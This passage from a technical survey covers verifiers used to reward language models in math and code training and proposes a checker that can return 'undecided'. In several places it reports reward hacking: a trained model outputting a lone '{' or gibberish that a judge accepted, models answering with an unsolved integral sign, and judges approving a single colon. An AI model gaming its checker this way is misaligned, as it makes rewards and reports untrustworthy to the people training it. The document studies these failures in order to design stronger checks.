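When a small language model fine-tuned as a judge rechecked Math-Verify's rejections, the rewards jumped after about 450 iterations, while accuracy according to GPT-4o dropped steeply. The model being trained had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. On a fixed set of responses, this judge had been more accurate than the same model before fine-tuning, so it would have looked like the better choice in a test before the training run. Another judge, xVerify, gives its verdict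 directly instead of writing out its reasoning first. The rewards in its run always differed from GPT-4o's verdicts by less than 0.004.

The stable Math-Verify run is good evidence that rule-based checking can remain reliable during training, but it gives little evidence of whether a loose relative tolerance would, because both configurations of Math-Verify in Xin's audit rejected every off-by-one answer, whatever its size.

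*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for small effects, though it studies programming rather than mathematics. Its checker is a set of tests, and a wrong program passes if no test exposes its mistake. Like a comparison with a tolerance, this checker accepts the same wrong answer every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Only the tests differed, and each version was run with five random seeds.

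Zhang chose the main comparison and the success criterion before the runs. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on 292 new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points. Two other model families also showed no large loss from training with the weaker tests.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the stronger tests, and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of a fault in the stronger tests or a time limit. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stronger tests, so all the positive advantage went to failing programs. Yet these programs' share of the rewards didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training for the two other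 families. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing errors without teaching the models to make them more often.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference from the arithmetic experiments. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, and the 55 wrong programs from the largest lasting source of false acceptances were all different. With a 10% tolerance, by contrast, the same habit works on every question. Zhang's runs were also short, and the models were small. Both versions gained only about 2 points on the new tasks, and the data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of that gain.

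*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on access-control policies, where a program can determine the right verdict exactly, and deliberately weakened the checker that gave the rewards. Training with the main weakened checker lowered true performance in every repeated run, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. Here too, the researchers had designed the error, whereas the error in Zhang's study came from tests that people already used.

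### Numerical tolerances in real training

No published training study appears to have measured how many wrong answers pass because of a deployed checker's own tolerance, or how those answers affect the model. None of the sixteen studies that Gupta and Joshi compare in their survey measured either. Egashira and colleagues studied the most similar mechanism, but they built the tolerance into the checker themselves, and their questions were all sums of decimals.

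The nearest case with a working numerical checker is *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), which trained models on integrals and checked their answers at five random points between −10 and 10. Around each point, the checker integrated the function numerically over an interval of length 0.1 and compared the result with the candidate answer. It accepted relative differences of up to 1%.

Some ordinary mistakes can pass this test. The integral of $x^4+1$ is $x^5/5 + x$, and if a model omits the last term, its relative error is about $1/(x^4+1)$. That is below 1% when $|x|$ is above about 3.15, so the wrong answer passes at all five points about 15% of the time.

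Early versions of the models got past the checker in a simpler way, by answering with the integral sign itself or other degenerate forms. Presumably the checker evaluated the unsolved integral numerically and got the right value. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters for such answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model then scored 73% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, when graded against the official solutions. So the loose tolerance didn't prevent a good result. We don't know whether a stricter one would have given a better result, because they didn't train with one for comparison or report a false acceptance rate.

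The experiments suggest that a search for errors a model could learn with today's tolerances should focus on wrong answers that the model already produces fairly often and that pass on many different questions.

Decimal approximations meet both conditions. If the reference is $\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}$, `math_equal` accepts 3.1463, and giving five significant digits works for every closed-form constant. Most such approximations come from correct reasoning, so their conditional advantage should be positive, and a stall is more likely than a collapse. The model would get good at estimating values and have no incentive to find exact forms. It would also earn the reward when it drops small terms, as in the example where a model replaces an infinite sum with an integral.

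Models can also easily learn to make errors in large whole numbers, because they already make them in long arithmetic and in counting, but these errors pass on fewer questions. Of the 1,287 whole-number references for which the cascade in Xin's audit judged off-by-one answers, 206 (16%) were 10,000 or more. On the rest, the checker still accepts only the exact number. Egashira and colleagues' runs with occasional exact verdicts suggest that exact checking on these questions may be enough to keep the model learning, provided that careful arithmetic on small numbers carries over to large ones. A dataset like GSM-Hard, where large numbers are common, offers less protection.

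Cancellation is harder to exploit. A model would have to write a wrong formula whose rounding error brings it close to the reference, and would need a new one for almost every question. Such formulas are rare among ordinary answers and seldom appear with correct reasoning. In the experiment with phrases, rare patterns of that kind faded during training.

A powerful search can still find gaps in a numerical check that a model would be unlikely to find by chance. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs over many rounds. When a checker tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the system sometimes found solutions that exploited the gaps, because a function can be positive at every tested point and negative in between. AlphaEvolve searched for programs and did not train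 a model on the checker's verdicts, but training also favours whatever scores well.

An output that passes on every question is a greater danger than cancellation, as the integral sign and the "{" show. A numerical checker may accept other such outputs. If it skips undefined test points and doesn't require a minimum number of usable ones, it would accept $\sqrt{-1-x^2}$ as the answer to any question, because that formula has no real value anywhere. In a group of eight where the other seven outputs fail, the formula would receive the full +2.65.

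## Designing a checker that can answer "undecided"

Most answer checkers have only two verdicts, so when a comparison runs out of time they have to count the answer as right or wrong. The checker in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, allows five seconds for a comparison and counts every timeout, parsing error and exception as a failure to match. The paper says this keeps the grader deterministic. But a comparison that finishes in time on a fast computer can time out on a slow or busy one, so the same answer can pass on one machine and fail on another.

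Programs that compare logical formulas can already return "inconclusive" as a third verdict. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a solver to check language models' translations of English sentences into formal logic. The solver searches for a situation in which two formulas disagree. If it proves that none exists, the program certifies the translation. If it finds one, that situation is a counterexample, and if it runs out of time, the comparison is inconclusive. The same three verdicts suit mathematical answers: equal, different and undecided.

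### What to store with the question

The question's author should store the domain of the variables along with the answer's type and, if the question asks for an approximation, the tolerance. The prompt should also state the domain, as ASyMOB's prompts do, so that the model and the checker use the same assumptions.

Without a stored domain, the verdict depends on who configured the checker. Existing instructions for model judges conflict, though any of them can be right for a particular question. *AgentMath* (2025) instructs the judge to reject a rewrite that changes the domain in a way that affects the conclusion, while *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs it not to check the domain at all. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) lists the step from $(x^2-1)/(x+1)$ to $x-1$ as an acceptable simplification, although the fraction has no value at $x = -1$.

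The checker should parse the reference answer when the author adds the question, before any model attempts it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves out a question if its reference solution has no boxed answer, but counts a model's response as wrong if it has no boxed answer, because the right answer is still known. Reference answers that come from software also need a second check. Shalyt and colleagues found that WolframAlpha returned a false result for one of their limit problems.

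### The procedure

1. Extract and parse the candidate answer, keeping decimals as exact fractions, so that 0.1 becomes 1/10. If the response has no final answer, or its answer still contains the integral or sum that the question asks for, mark it wrong. If there is an answer but the parser can't read it, return "undecided".
2. If the question asks for an approximation, compute a ball for the difference and add digits until the whole ball lies inside or outside the stored tolerance. Use no tolerance in any other step.
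3. If both answers are whole numbers or fractions, compare them exactly.
4. If both are quotients of polynomials, evaluate them at a random point modulo a random prime between $2^{60}$ and $2^{61}$. If the values differ, return "different". If they agree, return "equal", after expanding the difference if it is short enough.
5. If neither answer has variables, compute a ball for the difference with 64 bits and then with 128. If either ball excludes 0, return "different".
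6. If there are variables, do the same at 20 random points from the stored domain, entered as exact fractions. Draw equal shares from several ranges of size, and add points on both sides of any place where a formula changes its definition. If a ball excludes 0 at a point where both formulas have values, return "different".
7. If no difference has turned up, look for a proof of equality by simplification, gaps around zero or proved relations. If there is one, return "equal".
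8. Otherwise raise the precision to 4,096 bits. If every ball still contains 0, return "undecided" with the reason and the evidence so far.

For indefinite integrals, the checker differentiates both answers before step 4.

| Kind of answer | "Different" | "Equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Approximations | Proved, for the stored tolerance | Proved, for the stored tolerance |
| Whole numbers and fractions | Proved | Proved |
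| Quotients of polynomials | Proved | Proved after expansion; otherwise wrong with probability below $10^{-15}$ |
| Constants | Proved | Proved |
| Other formulas | Proved | Proved |

The bound of $10^{-15}$ holds if the difference has degree 100 or less and coefficients of up to 300 digits. The random point is then a root with probability at most about $10^{-16}$. The risk that the prime divides every coefficient adds less than $6 \times 10^{-16}$, since at most 16 of the roughly $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ primes in the range can divide them all. A "proved" verdict relies on the parser having read both answers correctly, the software having no bugs and the simplifier applying only rules that hold on the stored domain.

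Even when the checker answers "undecided", agreement at random points can be strong evidence that two formulas are equal. No general bound exists on the chance of missing a difference, because two formulas may differ on only a small part of the domain. But many answers contain only powers, exponentials, sines and similar functions, with no absolute values or jumps inside the domain. On an interval, the difference of two such formulas is either 0 everywhere or 0 only at isolated points, which a random draw almost never hits. After twenty agreements, the only plausible differences are those too small for the precision to detect, such as the one between $\tanh x$ and 1 at large $x$.

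Step 6 also needs points at which both formulas have values. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover formulas from data, finds such points automatically. It starts from one valid point and widens a box around it in each direction, taking smaller steps when the wider box fails. For $\log(5 - \sqrt{x^2+y^2})$, which has real values inside a circle of radius 5, the final box has $x$ between −4.47 and 4.47 and $y$ between −2.22 and 2.22. This covers about half of the disc, so a checker should grow several boxes from different starting points. Drawing points from a fixed range is worse. *ERBench* compares formulas at 1,000 points with coordinates between −100 and 100, and only about two of them would lie inside this circle.

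### Three candidates

If a chessboard has one grain of wheat on its first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before, its 64 squares hold $2^{64}-1$, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. A model that answers $2^{64}$ is off by one. Binary64 stores both numbers as $2^{64}$, so a checker that converts them accepts the wrong answer even with zero tolerance. Step 3 compares them as exact integers, which proves they differ, and returns "different". For numbers too long to write out, such as $2^{10^{12}}-1$, the checker can compare remainders modulo a prime. Computing the remainder in this example takes about 40 squarings.

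For the badly conditioned case, let the reference be $1/(\sqrt{x^2+1}+x)$ for positive $x$ and the candidate $\sqrt{x^2+1}-x$. They are equal. At $x = 10^9$, binary64 gives $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for the reference and 0 for the candidate, and a relative tolerance rejects the right answer. With 64-bit balls, the candidate comes out as $5 \times 10^{-10}$ with a radius below $10^{-10}$, and the ball for the difference contains 0. It still does with 128 bits, so the procedure goes on to look for a proof. Write $s$ for $\sqrt{x^2+1}$ and put the difference over a common denominator. Its numerator is

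$$(s-x)(s+x) - 1 = s^2 - x^2 - 1,$$

which becomes 0 when $x^2+1$ replaces $s^2$. The denominator is never 0, so the checker returns "equal", and this is proved.

The last candidate is wrong on only part of the domain. The correct distance between 1 and a positive number $x$ is $|x-1|$, but a model gives $x-1$, which is wrong when $x$ is below 1. If the checker drew 20 points uniformly from 0 to 10, it would miss the error about 12% of the time, because every point would be above 1. If each tenfold range from 0.01 to 100 is equally likely, each point has a one-in-two chance of falling below 1, and the chance of missing the error drops to about one in a million. The extra points on either side of $x = 1$, where the absolute value changes its definition, remove that risk. At $x = 2/5$, the two values are 3/5 and −3/5, so the formulas are different.

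If every test point had missed the error, the checker would have found no proof of equality and returned "undecided". An unlucky choice of test points can therefore prevent a verdict, but it can't make the checker accept this wrong answer. If the question had specified $x > 1$, the two formulas would be equal, and the checker would prove it in step 7.

### A working system with four outcomes

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, use a similar set of verdicts to correct a model while it is still writing. Their program picks out each equation from the text and splits a chain such as $a = b = c$ into two claims. It skips definitions. It also skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, since these usually state a condition to solve. It then compares the two sides of each remaining equation numerically, using ASyMOB's method, and returns "holds",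 "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout".

The program acts only on a "fails" verdict. It deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty equation and inserts a short remark, written as if by the model, that the line is wrong because the two values disagree, and includes both values. The model continues from there. The program gives no hint of the right answer and interrupts at most three times per question.

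A result of "holds" means only that the numbers agreed. A result of "fails" isn't a proof either, because the comparison has no guaranteed error bound and doesn't use the assumptions about symbols given in the question.

Three models attempted 2,700 ASyMOB problems five times each, with and without the checks:

| Model | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks | Answers interrupted |
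|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time, and the responses became 6% to 7% longer. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among answers with a failed check and didn't measurably change among the rest. This is good evidence that the corrections themselves caused the gain.

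The checks find only some of the mistakes. Depending on the model, 22% to 72% of the wrong answers written without intervention contained an equation that failed a check. The rest went wrong in ways that checking individual equations can't detect, such as a misread question or a poor strategy.

Many failed checks also occurred in answers that ended correctly. Qwen3-30B had a failed check in more than half of its answers, but only 37.6% of its answers were wrong without intervention. Even if the checks caught 72% of those, about half of the answers with a failed check must have reached the right result unaided. Some of these failed checks probably flagged mistakes that the model later corrected, and others may have been false alarms. A false alarm here causes only a short detour, but a checker that computes rewards would have to produce fewer of them.

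### What to do with undecided answers

Let $q$ be the share of undecided answers that are right, which a person can estimate by reviewing a sample. If the checker accepts all undecided answers, a share $1-q$ of them become false acceptances. If it rejects them all, a share $q$ become false rejections. When one false acceptance does as much harm as $w$ false rejections, accepting them is better only if

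$$q > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

For a benchmark, $w$ is about 1 because both errors move the score by the same amount, so the threshold is 50%. In training, $w$ should be higher because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass, whereas it tends to learn to avoid false rejections. If $w$ is 9, at least 90% of the undecided answers must be right. Gupta and Joshi found that some researchers recommend putting precision first, while others recommend maximising $J$, which gives the two error rates equal weight. $q$ can fall during training if the model learns which formulas the checker can't decide, so an estimate from the start of a run can become too high.

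Before applying any such rule, engineers can try to reduce the number of undecided cases. More precision rarely helps, because answers that agree to 4,096 bits already agree to more than 1,200 digits. Trying the proof again with another simplifier or a library such as Calcium is more promising. If the parser couldn't read the answer, a language model can translate it, as in ASyMOB.

A model judge can give a verdict on any remaining case, but its instructions may let through errors that the earlier checks were meant to catch. *AgentMath* tells its judge to treat two numbers as equivalent if they differ by no more than 1.0, which would accept a count of the grains on the chessboard that is off by one. *CoSineVerifier* allows answers that match after rounding to two decimals, so 3.15 would pass for $\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}$. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* is stricter and requires exactly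 the same value or expression.

Judges can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. The checker can prevent this by sending the judge only the two parsed formulas and the domain instead of the response. A panel of judges, like the one Snopov and Magai use, adds less protection than it seems to. According to another study in the survey, nine leading judges make such similar errors that they count as about two independent votes.

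People can often review every undecided answer on a benchmark. If they can't, the score can be a range. Suppose the checker proves that 700 of a model's 1,000 answers equal the reference answers and 270 don't, leaving 30 undecided. The true score is then between 70% and 73%. *ERBench* has a cruder version of this range. Its symbolic test counts every unproved equality as a failure, which gives the lower limit, and its numerical test gives the upper limit. The two limits were the same in practice, so *ERBench* now runs only the numerical test, which is faster. But the upper limit isn't guaranteed, because rounding can make a numerical test reject a right answer.

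Training needs a decision for each response within seconds. Suppose that a group of eight has two answers proved equal, five proved different and one undecided. GRPO then computes these advantages:

| Treatment of the undecided answer | Equal | Different | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the group | +1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

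A reward of 1 is the riskiest choice because it encourages the model to write formulas that the checker can't decide. A reward of 0 penalises the answer even if it is right. Leaving the answer out avoids both errors, and there is some evidence for doing so from a related problem. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method of that name, reports that accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30% to 36% when responses cut off at the length limit were left out. Gupta and Joshi cite later work in which leaving out such responses helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

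But leaving out undecided answers spares them the penalty for being wrong, so their share of responses can grow as training makes other wrong answers rarer. A sensible compromise is to give 0 when the response has no readable final answer, leave out cases where the checker reached its own limits, and track how often each happens. A steady rise in undecided answers is a reason to stop the run and read some of them.

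### Time limits in training

Each round of sampling in *DAPO*'s experiments covers 512 questions with 16 responses each, or 8,192 answers. *ERBench* measured an average of 2.55 seconds for a symbolic comparison in SymPy and 0.03 seconds for a numerical one. At those speeds, comparing all 8,192 answers symbolically would take 5.8 hours of processor time, or about five and a half minutes on 64 cores. Comparing them numerically would take four seconds on the same cores.

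This is why the procedure checks for differences before trying to prove equality. If half the answers are wrong and the numerical step rejects nearly all of those, only about half the answers reach the simplifier. The 16 responses to a question often share a final answer, and the checker needs to examine each distinct answer only once. Actual running time should be lower still, because many answers are plain numbers, which take microseconds to check.

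A single slow comparison can hold up the whole batch, so the checker also needs a time limit. Xin ran every comparison in a separate process, so that a program could end one without stopping the others, with a five-second limit, and recorded crashes and timeouts as separate outcomes. The main limits should be the precision and the number of rewriting steps, because these are the same on every machine and make verdicts reproducible. The time limit should be long enough that comparisons rarely reach it.

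Model judges add more time. Gupta and Joshi report that training took 25.7% longer when one pipeline sent a judge every answer its rule-based checker rejected. Sending only the undecided answers should add much less time.

### Questions with answers that are easy to compare

An author can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for a whole number. *DAPO* took this approach to avoid errors from formula parsers. A language model rewrote questions that had other kinds of answers, producing a training set of about 17,000 questions with integer answers.

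The paper's own example shows what can go wrong. The question asks for the smallest possible $x$ that satisfies

$$x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113 = 0,$$

and the stored answer is $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten question says that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. But completing the squares gives $(x-11)^2+(y-8)^2 = 72$, so the smallest $x$ is actually $11-6\sqrt{2}$. The stored answer is wrong, and nobody would notice from the new version, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19. A model that makes the same mistake as the stored answer gets the full reward.

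The new question doesn't have a unique answer either, because it doesn't require $n$ to be free of square factors. A model may also write $6\sqrt{2}$ as $3\sqrt{8}$ or $\sqrt{72}$, which gives totals of 22 and 84. Another question in the paper asks for $k+m$ when the answer is $k/m$, without requiring lowest terms, so 3/4 gives 7 and 6/8 gives 14. Both faults are easy to fix. The questions can require lowest terms and an $n$ without square factors, and the new one can ask for $k+100m+10{,}000n$, which is 20,611 for the right answer and 60,211 for the stored one.

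A checker can fail to extract an answer even when the answer is a whole number. *DAPO*'s official grader looks for the number after "Answer:" in the last 300 characters of a response. Qwen3 models often put the number in a displayed formula, sometimes on the next line. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) extended the parser to read these layouts and kept the comparison rule the same. One Qwen3 model's score rose from 6.28% to 24.34%.

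FrontierMath's looser rule also allows objects that SymPy can express, but it still excludes proofs and objects with no standard notation. Requiring a whole number has greater drawbacks, because it no longer rewards a model for presenting a formula in a useful form, and a small whole number is easier to guess than a formula. For questions about exact expressions, storing a type and domain preserves more of what the question is meant to test.

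### Testing the checker and reporting its settings

Engineers can test a checker before they use it by planting pairs whose correct verdict they already know:

| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict | Fault that the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | "0.5" followed by a full stop | Equal | Careless extraction |
| $2^{64}-1$ | $2^{64}$ | Different | Rounding or a tolerance on whole numbers |
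| $\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}$ | 3.1463 | Different | A tolerance on exact constants |
| $e^{-800}$ | $e^{-900}$ | Different | Underflow |
| $2\sin^2(x/2)/x^2$ | $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ | Equal | Cancellation at small $x$ |
| $\lvert x-1\rvert$, for positive $x$ | $x-1$ | Different | Too few kinds of test points |
| Any formula | $\sqrt{-1-x^2}$ | Never "equal" | Acceptance without usable points |
| 1 | $\exp(-e^{-e^{20}})$ | Undecided at 4,096 bits | A guess in place of a proof |

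The wrong answers used to test a checker have to be near misses. *ERBench* tested its two methods on equivalent pairs, made by rewriting formulas with SymPy, and on wrong formulas made by replacing $x$ with $x+1$. Both methods classified every pair correctly. But for most formulas, that replacement changes the value greatly at almost every point, so even a check with a loose tolerance would detect it. A coefficient that is wrong in its sixth digit would have been a harder test.

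The results should show how often the checker gave a verdict separately from how often it was right. In Xin's audit, the cascade correctly accepted every equivalent pair it judged, but it gave no verdict on any of the 2,062 pairs with unreduced fractions or the 634 pairs with sets. For such groups, Xin reports "not applicable" instead of an error rate of 0%.

Xin recommends that papers name the checker, its version, its extraction settings and the software it runs on. For the audit, Xin had to use one fixed version of ANTLR, a parsing tool, because the checkers behaved differently with other versions. Papers that use a numerical checker also need to report the tolerance for each type of answer, the highest precision, the number and range of the test points, the random seed, the time limit and how undecided answers are treated.

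For training runs, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training. They also advise reporting the reward from a more reliable checker next to the training reward, naming the checker used for the final evaluation, and releasing the individual verdicts. Other researchers can then rerun the comparisons under stricter settings and see which verdicts change.
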